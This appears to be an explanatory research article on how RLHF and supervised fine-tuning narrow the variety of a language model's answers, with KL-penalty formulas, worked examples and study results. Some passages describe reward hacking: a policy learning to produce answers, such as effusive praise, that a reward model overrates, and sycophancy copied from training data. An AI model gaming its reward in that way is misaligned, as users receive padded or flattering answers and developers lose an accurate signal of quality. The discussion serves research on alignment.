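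Across six benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' model had a hallucination rate 23 percentage points lower than the model they started from and gave 23% more correct facts, and a judge model rated its answers no less helpful. So a factuality reward that also rewards detail and relevance need not make answers shorter or vaguer. However, the team used a faster version of a fact checker to compute the training reward and the original version to measure hallucination. A false claim that both versions mark as true would have been rewarded in training and counted as correct in the test.

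## Why does maximising reward narrow the range of answers?

Variety can shrink even when every score is right, unlike padding, flattery and false confidence, which spread when raters or reward models score answers wrongly. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives the top-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* points out that neither a perfect reward model nor a perfect search through all possible answers would change this.

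A policy that maximises reward alone always gives the highest-scoring answer, even when its lead is small. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so the policy gives that answer 100% of the time. The amount of variety a KL penalty preserves depends on its weight, β, and on the gaps between rewards.

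### Four jokes

Suppose a model knows four acceptable jokes. If the SFT examples contain them in proportions of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the ideal SFT model tells them in the same proportions. RLHF then starts from this model and uses a reward model that scores the jokes between 0.7 and 1.0. Under the ideal RLHF policy, each joke's probability is its probability under the SFT model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the four probabilities sum to 1. They depend on β as follows.

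| Joke | After SFT | Reward | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.1 | RLHF, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1.0 | 44% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 30% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| C | 20% | 0.8 | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| D | 10% | 0.7 | 8% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Effective number of jokes | 3.6 | | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The effective number is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ p log p. It would be 4 if the model told all four jokes equally often and 1 if it always told the same one.

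The rewards differ so little that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose A over D in only 57% of comparisons. But at β = 0.1, the ideal policy produces A 80 times as often as D, compared with 4 times as often after SFT.

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse, but the probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, the model would tell joke B about once in 29,000 requests.

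The loss of variety also depends on which jokes score well. If the rewards were reversed, from 0.7 for A to 1.0 for D, the proportions at β = 0.1 would be 9%, 17%, 31% and 43%, and the effective number would fall only to 3.5. Moderate optimisation therefore narrows the output most when the reward model gives higher scores to what the reference model already tends to write, which is likely if raters prefer familiar text. With a small enough β, the policy produces one joke almost every time in either case.

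### Forward and reverse KL divergence

A common explanation for the contrast with SFT is that the two methods use KL divergence in opposite directions. For a policy π and a target distribution p, the two directions are

forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y)/π(y)]

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y)/p(y)]

Forward KL averages over the target's answers, and reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers.

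SFT minimises forward KL, with the example answers as the target. Its cross-entropy loss is this divergence plus the entropy of the examples, which training can't change. Suppose a policy drops joke D and divides its 10% among the other three in proportion. The reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, because a joke that the policy never tells adds nothing to the sum. The forward KL is infinite, because D is in the data and the policy gives it a probability of zero. If the policy told D 0.1% of the time, the forward KL would still be 0.37 nats. A policy trained with SFT therefore has to give some probability to every answer in the data.

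RLHF uses reverse KL as the penalty for moving away from the reference model and as the distance from the ideal policy that training minimises. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak in the distribution) and forward KL "mass-covering". These labels seem to explain why RLHF loses variety and SFT keeps it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the labels only describe what happens when a policy can't match its target. If researchers fit a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it across both. But a language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, and both divergences are zero only when the policy matches the target exactly. If the target includes all four jokes in good proportion, a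 policy that matches it will produce all four, whichever divergence the training minimises.

Lambert argues that SFT can preserve less of a model's earlier knowledge than reinforcement learning, although a naive reading of the labels suggests the opposite. SFT's forward KL objective can pull probability away from what the model already does to cover the new examples, whereas reinforcement learning can shift some of the model's answers towards higher reward and leave the rest unchanged.

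### A target that is already narrow

If the direction of the divergence isn't decisive, the shape of the target matters more. For any two answers a and b, the constant Z cancels out of the closed-form solution, which leaves

log [π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

When two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, at any β. Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods and the reference model uses one of them 15 times as often as the other. If both earn a reward of 1, the ideal policy also uses it 15 times as often. Weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer method more common relative to the other, so if SFT has already narrowed the model's answers, this kind of training won't broaden them.

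When the rewards differ, the gap is divided by β and then exponentiated. GX-Chen and colleagues use the example of a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value for β. If the two answers started out equally likely, the ideal policy makes the one with the higher reward more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that collapse is the natural result of solving the RLHF problem correctly, so better optimisation algorithms would not prevent it.

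They also work out what happens if developers use forward KL for the penalty. The ideal policy becomes

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four jokes at β = 0.1, this gives 70%, 19%, 8% and 3%, an effective number of 2.4 instead of 2.1. At β = 0.01 it gives 96%, 3%, 1% and 0.3%. The output is still narrow, but the rarer jokes remain far more likely than under reverse KL.

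Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with another f-divergence, the broad family KL belongs to, does not remove the bias in the ideal solution. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that the choice still matters in practice. Its penalty uses answers sampled from the initial model, and in maths and database-query experiments it improved success both on the first attempt and over several attempts. The two findings may be compatible, because a penalty can leave the target biased and still keep uncommon answers likely enough to turn up when a user tries repeatedly.

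### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* compares KL-penalised RL to Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. It uses this comparison to separate two steps of fine-tuning, either of which can go wrong on its own. Developers first define a target distribution, then train a model to approximate it.

The paper also argues that RLHF succeeds more because of the KL penalty than because of reward maximisation. Reinforcement learning without the penalty makes text less fluent and less varied. Some methods that don't use reinforcement learning, and instead minimise the divergence from a target distribution, work well. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) likewise treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way to condition a pretrained model, much like prompting.

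Conditioning need not reduce the variety of answers much. If the only requirement is that the model never swears, conditioning removes every answer that contains a swear word and leaves the others in their original proportions.

The Bayesian reading sounds more reassuring than GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, but both start from the same formula. A Bayesian update gives a narrow distribution when the evidence is strong, and lowering β has the same effect as strengthening the evidence. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is exp(r) to the tenth power, so each preference counts as if ten independent observations had all agreed. The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective, but it doesn't show that developers choose a sensible β.

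### Collapse that training adds

In practice, training can also produce a narrower range of answers than the ideal policy would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the ideal policy would keep the base model's ratio between the two numbers. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The runs that settled on 2 are stronger evidence that training missed its target, because the ideal policy would still favour 1 at any β.

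Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Training maximises the expected return, which is the average reward over the policy's own answers, so each answer affects the update in proportion to how often the policy gives it. They analyse a simple model in which every answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. Training by gradient ascent on the expected return then changes the ratio of two answers i and j at the rate

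d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, here its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But probability times advantage, pa, is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though both earn the same reward. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the equation gives A 78% and B 21%.

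Sinha and colleagues' theorem covers an objective with no KL term. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the reference model. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far, as a claim about RLHF, when they call the collapse inevitable under their objective and say that a KL penalty merely opposes it. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the correct answers' advantages shrink towards zero.

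Their experiments do show the effect in practice. In one, a policy moved through a grid to either of two end points with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The researchers trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The policy reached both end points early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus.

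*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) reaches a different result for GRPO. In its equations, the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes only if their advantages differ, so A and B would stay at 5 to 3. The results differ because the two analyses idealise a training step differently. Sinha and colleagues use ordinary gradient ascent on separate logits, which introduces the extra factor p. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar treat the answers as a population in which each answer's share grows according to how far its reward exceeds the average. Neither analysis is exact for a language model, because changing the weights to favour one answer also changes the probabilities of many others.

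Chance can cause collapse even if the average update is neutral. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that random variation between small batches changes the shares of different correct answers until a few dominate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a small population by luck. The typical fluctuation shrinks with the square root of the number of answers in the group, so sampling four times as many answers halves it. A lower learning rate also reduces the fluctuations.

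In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulate how chance can start the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe. They used GRPO to train a policy on a problem with three correct answers, starting from equal probabilities. When one correct answer happened to come up more often, it received a larger update, which made it more likely to come up again. Eventually one answer, determined by chance, had nearly all the probability.

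An answer that becomes rare has few chances to recover. If the policy gives it 1% of the time and each group contains 16 answers, it appears in only 15% of groups. In the rest it earns no reward, however good it is. Lochab and colleagues set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0 throughout, so their results show the effect of the reward term alone. A KL penalty would raise the value of an answer as it became rarer relative to the reference model, but only if training still sampled it.

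### When raters have different tastes

The reward model turns many people's choices into one score per answer, and this creates another route to collapse. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when a share q of raters prefers answer A and the rest prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices with a reward gap of log[q/(1 − q)]. If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the ideal policy gives them in the ratio

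A : B = q^(1/β) : (1 − q)^(1/β)

The same result holds for DPO. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives answer A.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, when a modest majority of raters prefers one answer, the model gives that answer almost every time.

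An 80–20 split could mean that every rater prefers A about 80% of the time, or that a fifth of them always prefer B. The comparisons alone don't show which, and the reward gap is the same in both cases. In the second case, users who share the minority's taste would almost never see the answer they like, even though the reward model predicted the overall split perfectly.

Word choice can become uniform in the same way. Slocum and colleagues argue that when a reader has no strong preference between two synonyms, RLHF would still settle on one of them nearly all the time. This requires the ratings to favour one word at least slightly, because with an exact 50–50 split the reward gap is zero and the words keep their reference ratio. But at β = 0.1, a 55–45 split makes one word about seven times as common as the other.

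Setting β to 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model is neutral. Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty carries the reference model's bias into the trained policy even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. For example, if 80% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, the ideal policy at β = 1 gives A 31% of the time. A higher β would bring the policy closer to the reference model, and a low enough β would exaggerate the majority. A β of about 0.39 reproduces the 80–20 split in this case, but a different question would need a different value.

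### When is a narrow range useful?

Developers often want a model to concentrate on the best answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* says that in translation or summarisation, people may care only about the single best output. It adds that keeping a full range of answers still has advantages, because developers can measure the model's uncertainty and can often get better results by comparing several samples.

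Raters may also disagree because some of them make mistakes. In the dialogue dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this is probably random noise. When it is, favouring the majority helps cancel out individual mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their own method performed worse when they pushed it towards matching the raters' proportions exactly.

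Maths training provides some direct evidence for concentration. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL penalties on a small Qwen3 model and reports better results with reverse KL. It suggests that forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful for mathematical reasoning.

The value of variety depends partly on how many attempts a user makes. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If the reference model uses both equally, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 chooses constructions 98% of the time. A single attempt is then much more likely to use constructions than it would be under a 60–40 policy, which helps when constructions are the right approach. But if only coordinates work, ten attempts have a 16% chance of including one that uses them, compared with 99%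 under the 60–40 policy.

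## How much variety is lost at each stage of training?

The four-joke calculation describes an ideal policy. To measure variety in real models, researchers sample many answers from the checkpoint at the end of each training stage and compare how varied the answers are. The two most detailed comparisons seem to conflict. In one from 2024, RLHF removed much of the variety that SFT had left. In the other, from 2026, SFT caused the largest losses, and reinforcement learning removed very little.

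### Measuring variety

Both comparisons use 16 answers to each prompt. Per-input diversity is the variety among those 16 answers. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts, taking one answer per prompt. A model that always tells one joke about cats and a different one about dogs has no per-input diversity but some across-input diversity.

No single number captures how much a set of texts differs, so researchers use several:

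- **Distinct word sequences.** Software counts the different sequences of one to five tokens and divides by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. The division corrects for length, because long texts repeat common words more often.
- **Embedding distance.** A network called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs, so 0 means that all the answers are alike.
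- **Logical contradiction.** A classifier judges whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Sets with more contradictions score higher.
- **Effective number of answers.** The Vendi Score is the exponential of an entropy, like the effective number of jokes, but researchers compute it from embedding similarities. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16.

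These measures can move in opposite directions. Two stories with the same plot told in different words are far apart on the first measure and close on the second. Embeddings can also miss similarities between stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that stories still had the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve variety.

Measured variety also depends on the sampling temperature. Software raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales, so a 70–30 split between two tokens becomes about 80–20 at a temperature of 0.6 and 60–40 at a temperature of 2. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different amounts of variety if they use different temperatures. RLHF also usually makes answers longer, which is a problem because most of the measures depend on length to some extent.

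### The first reports

The phrase "mode collapse" caught on for language models after janus (2022) published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, a GPT-3 base model. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question, giving many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

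Raising the temperature didn't restore useful variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. A higher temperature makes both sensible alternatives and nonsense more likely. When janus altered a reply halfway through, the model often returned to the same closing sentence.

The post originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, as many people did at the time. After learning from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, janus added a correction. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given top marks. The best-known early example of collapse attributed to RLHF therefore came from a form of SFT. Human ratings had selected some of the training examples, much as in rejection sampling, so the training wasn't pure imitation of people.

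*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that its answers did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the fine-tuned models.

One commenter replied that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than its predecessor's, and that measuring the spread of single-token probabilities could miss this. janus's post includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally overoptimised for positive sentiment and that ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it began. Such a model could spread its probability over many plausible next words at every step and still always reach the same ending.

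O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguish variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison more carefully in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and their summaries, then with PPO at β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

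After RLHF, responses to the same prompt were much less diverse in both word sequences and embeddings. Diversity across prompts fell only slightly, and the logical measure showed no meaningful difference. When the same reward model picked the best of 16 samples, diversity across prompts was about the same as after SFT, or higher, so selection by the reward model can't fully explain the drop.

The LLaMA results appear only in charts, but the team also gives numbers for OPT, an older family of open models. These numbers are for the largest version the team tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

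| Measure | Per input: SFT | Per input: RLHF | Across inputs: SFT | Across inputs: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The per-input loss is large on all three measures. The across-input loss is absent here. Kirk and colleagues present that loss as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt, but it was clearest in the smallest OPT model and small in LLaMA, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the per-input loss.

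For general instructions, the team compared the SFT and RLHF models from *AlpacaFarm* and saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect this is because the diversity measures suit short texts and the RLHF answers were longer than the SFT answers. The SFT data may also have contributed, since text-davinci-003 wrote the examples and the SFT model was therefore already imitating a model trained with RLHF.

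RLHF reduced variety but gave better answers. GPT-4 rated the RLHF models above the SFT models on inputs both similar to and different from the training data, and the advantage was largest on multi-step instructions, which differed most from that data. The evidence is less clear for summaries of news articles. GPT-4 chose the RLHF summary over the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary over the reference 8% of the time, but human judges chose each over the reference 30% of the time, though they checked only 25 articles.

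Kirk and colleagues tried KL coefficients from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher values led to less per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the ideal policy, under which a higher coefficient should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The trained policies were therefore probably some way from the ideal. The paper doesn't explain the result.

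### From the base model onwards

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, starting with the base model, on 15 tasks including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions.

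OLMo 3's developers released three sets of models. The Think models reason before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
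|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss in both models that went through it. The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8, and the score on school maths problems fell to 1.3. Sixteen answers that all differ slightly from one another, by the Instruct models' final embedding distance of 0.11, would also score about 1.8, so that score doesn't imply two clearly different answers.

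Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' steep loss of variety to their training examples, about 2.3 million of which came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models' examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.

A detail missing from the Instruct row supports this explanation. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, so variety first fell to 38% of the base model's level and then rose to 62%. The second round recovered about 40% of the variety the first had removed. But because Instruct started from a model that had already collapsed, the two SFT figures aren't independent measurements of two datasets.

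Reasoning before answering didn't cause the loss of variety. Making the Think models skip their reasoning lowered their accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but their final answers remained as similar to one another as before on nearly every task.

The reinforcement learning column measures a stage that mainly used verifiable rewards and had no KL penalty, so it doesn't show the effect of RLHF. DPO is closer to RLHF because it trains on preferences, although in OLMo 3 many of those preferences came from pairing a large model's answers with a tiny model's. DPO removed 23 points from the Instruct models, which is 37% of the variety they had left after SFT. The Think models had little variety left before DPO, which removed about a tenth of it.

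RL-Zero training changed the models very little, which makes its 93% less impressive. On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time, while the RL-Zero models scored 50% to 61% and the finished Think model scored 93%. Judges found RL-Zero's stories no better than the base model's. Verifiable rewards can also narrow answers considerably. On the same maths problems, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's diversity in the reinforcement learning stage.

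When the Think models wrote stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model's stories used more varied wording but were more alike, so counting words alone would have missed much of the collapse. Judges still preferred the finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

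### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Losing variety is sometimes an improvement. If a model gives 16 answers to a sum and half are wrong in different ways, correcting the wrong ones makes the answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separate this improvement from a loss of variety among correct answers by measuring embedding distance twice, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

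Suppose training lowers the distance among all answers by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.15, and the distance among correct answers by 0.09, from 0.20 to 0.11. Then 60% of the lost variety comes from correct answers becoming more alike, and the other 40% comes from errors disappearing.

The share of lost variety that came from narrowing among correct answers varied by task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% in maths, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The last figure probably understates the narrowing, because measures of program structure showed that correct programs had become much more alike.

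Narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. RL-Zero's maths model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first try. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking a majority vote of 16 raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that as SFT raised single-attempt accuracy, the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts fell, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore it.

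In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure variety in open-ended tasks only among answers that are good enough to use. They gave models 108 programming prompts that described an input but not what to do with it. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something, and counted two valid programs as different if they gave different outputs.

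By standard measures, models trained with preferences often produced less varied output than base or SFT models. But they produced more distinct working programs, because many more of their programs ran. Suppose two models each write 100 programs. The first writes 20 that run, all different, and the second writes 90 that run, 40 of them distinct. The second model gives a user twice as many distinct working programs, even though its working programs repeat each other more.

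Shypula and colleagues found the same overall advantage for stories, using an AI model to judge quality and similarity. They compared released models from different developers, so differences in training data may explain part of the advantage.

### SFT moves variety towards its data

The recovery in OLMo 3's Instruct models suggests that SFT can add variety as well as remove it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, test this directly. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

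C(p) = Σ p(y)²

They then divide the model's value by the value for the people it should imitate. If people split 60–40 on a survey question, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Two answers from a model that splits 90–10 agree with probability 0.82, so the ratio is 1.58. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's.

The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on every survey. In a second experiment, which used programs written by people, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and SFT moved them towards 1 from both sides.

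Training on a small dataset can reduce variety at first. The model that started closest to the human level reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. One reason is that random errors raise, on average, the chance that two answers match. If half the training runs learn a 70–30 split and half learn 50–50, the average split is the correct 60–40, but the average chance of a match is (0.58 + 0.50)/2 = 0.54, above the true 0.52. A consistent bias in the model's probabilities can raise or lower the ratio.

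With enough data, the error has to shrink. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(π)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ π)

where p is the distribution of human answers and π is the model. The right-hand side contains forward KL, which SFT minimises. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the two chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1. The proof uses the fact that drawing two independent answers doubles the KL divergence, and then applies a standard inequality that limits how far probabilities can differ at a given KL.

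The ratio measures only the amount of variety, so a model that splits 40–60 where people split 60–40 has a ratio of 1 even though it favours the less popular answer. The result also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the answers developers want. If two models wrote all the examples, SFT will move the trained model's variety towards theirs.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring loss from different starting points. Kirk and colleagues measure how much variety RLHF removes after SFT, while Karouzos and colleagues measure every loss relative to the base model. Variety can fall sharply during SFT and again during preference training, as it does in OLMo 3's Instruct models.

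The SFT data also differed. The SFT model in the Reddit experiment was trained on varied summaries written by people, while OLMo 3's Think models were trained on the output of two related reasoning models. The survey results suggest that SFT would preserve much more variety in the Reddit experiment.

The rewards also differed. A test of correctness gives all correct answers the same score, but a learned reward model rarely does, and RLHF can magnify the small differences. This may be why PPO made the summaries so much less varied while RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, though RL-Zero also learned much less.

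The numbers are hard to compare directly because the two studies measured variety differently. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 that OLMo 3's developers recommend for the base model, and averaged over tasks in which answers vary for different reasons. Neither study changed the data, the reward and the measure one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the disagreement.

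### Can a prompt bring the missing answers back?

A narrow range of answers matters less if users can still get the others by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users still can after training. Their questions described everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, using SFT on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another.

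With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also increasingly chose that side when a prompt described the opposite value and told them to answer accordingly, even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and with both methods a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer. The experiments don't measure the strength of training on a common scale, so they can't show which method does the most damage. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers train commercial models for many aims at once.

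In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the value in the prompt. Less often, it could identify the matching answer but still chose the other one. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only on questions that asked which answer expressed a given value. This restored much of their ability to follow either side on request, but their default answers mostly stayed on the trained side.

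## Why does imitation have no reward to exploit, and what does it get wrong instead?

Imitation can change a model a lot. In OLMo 3, SFT removed far more of the base model's variety than reinforcement learning did. But imitation lacks the process behind reward hacking, in which the model produces answers that a reward model overrates and training makes them more common.

### Why SFT doesn't find overrated answers

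The two methods update a model in similar ways. Write ∇ log π(y) for the direction in which the model's weights must move to make answer y more likely. Leaving out the KL penalty, the updates are

reinforcement learning: the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own answers

SFT: the average of 1 · ∇ log π(y) over the examples

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that ordinary SFT is the special case in which every example has a reward of +1 and the dataset doesn't depend on the model.

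Suppose a model ends one answer in 10,000 with effusive praise, and a reward model overrates such answers. If RLHF samples a million answers, about 100 will end this way. Training then makes such answers more likely, so later batches contain more of them. SFT doesn't sample from the model. If no example contains the praise, no update favours it, and making the examples more likely leaves less probability for everything else. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) likewise describes rewards that measure the wrong thing as a problem in reinforcement learning that has little bearing on SFT with a fixed dataset.

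### Why features settle at the data's level

Suppose a share q of the examples has some feature, such as a closing summary, and the model produces it with probability p. The feature's contribution to the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and the slope of this is

(p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so training moves p towards q. If 30% of the examples end with a summary, a model that writes one 20% of the time will learn to do so more often, and one that does so 40% of the time will learn to do so less often. In the earlier example, RLHF raised the frequency of a feature from the same 30% to as much as 96%.

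Measurements in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) fit this. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and compared the models' style with ChatGPT's. The last column below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit for imitation.

| Feature | LLaMA before SFT | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
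|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

All three features levelled off at or just below ChatGPT's rate, except that tone overshot it by one point. A model that overused lists would have passed 83%.

### Bad examples and too many passes

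The training data may already show too much of a trait. ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, used an authoritative tone almost constantly, and SFT on its outputs copied that tone in full. The same may be true of flattery, since Yang and colleagues measured the largest rises in sycophantic advice during SFT, on data written largely by other models. The user gets the same padded answer whether a reward model's error caused the padding or SFT copied it from the data.

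The argument also assumes that the model learns the general pattern in the data. A small dataset usually has only one example answer per prompt, so on those prompts the training loss is lowest when the model gives that exact answer with probability 1. With enough passes over the data, the model can memorise the examples and do worse on new questions.

Unlike overoptimisation, developers can usually detect such overfitting by measuring the loss on examples they kept out of training. That loss isn't a perfect guide, and the InstructGPT team chose its SFT model by reward-model score instead. This brings a little reward optimisation back into SFT, but the reward model's errors have little effect when it is used only to choose among a few checkpoints.

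### When a reward model picks the examples

The argument that imitation has no reward to exploit fails if developers choose the training examples by their reward, as in rejection sampling. The dataset can then include answers that the reward model scored highly by mistake.

The selection becomes extreme after a few rounds of this procedure. A model that perfectly imitates best-of-N answers produces them without further selection. If developers then sample N answers from this model and keep the best, each winner is the best of N earlier winners, which amounts to best-of-N². After t rounds, the result is best-of-Nᵗ. With N = 16, three rounds are equivalent to best-of-4,096 and six rounds to best-of-17 million. In the earlier made-up example, the gain in gold reward was gone at an N of about 24 million, so six rounds would leave almost none of it. Real models imitate imperfectly, so the selection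 should build up more slowly.

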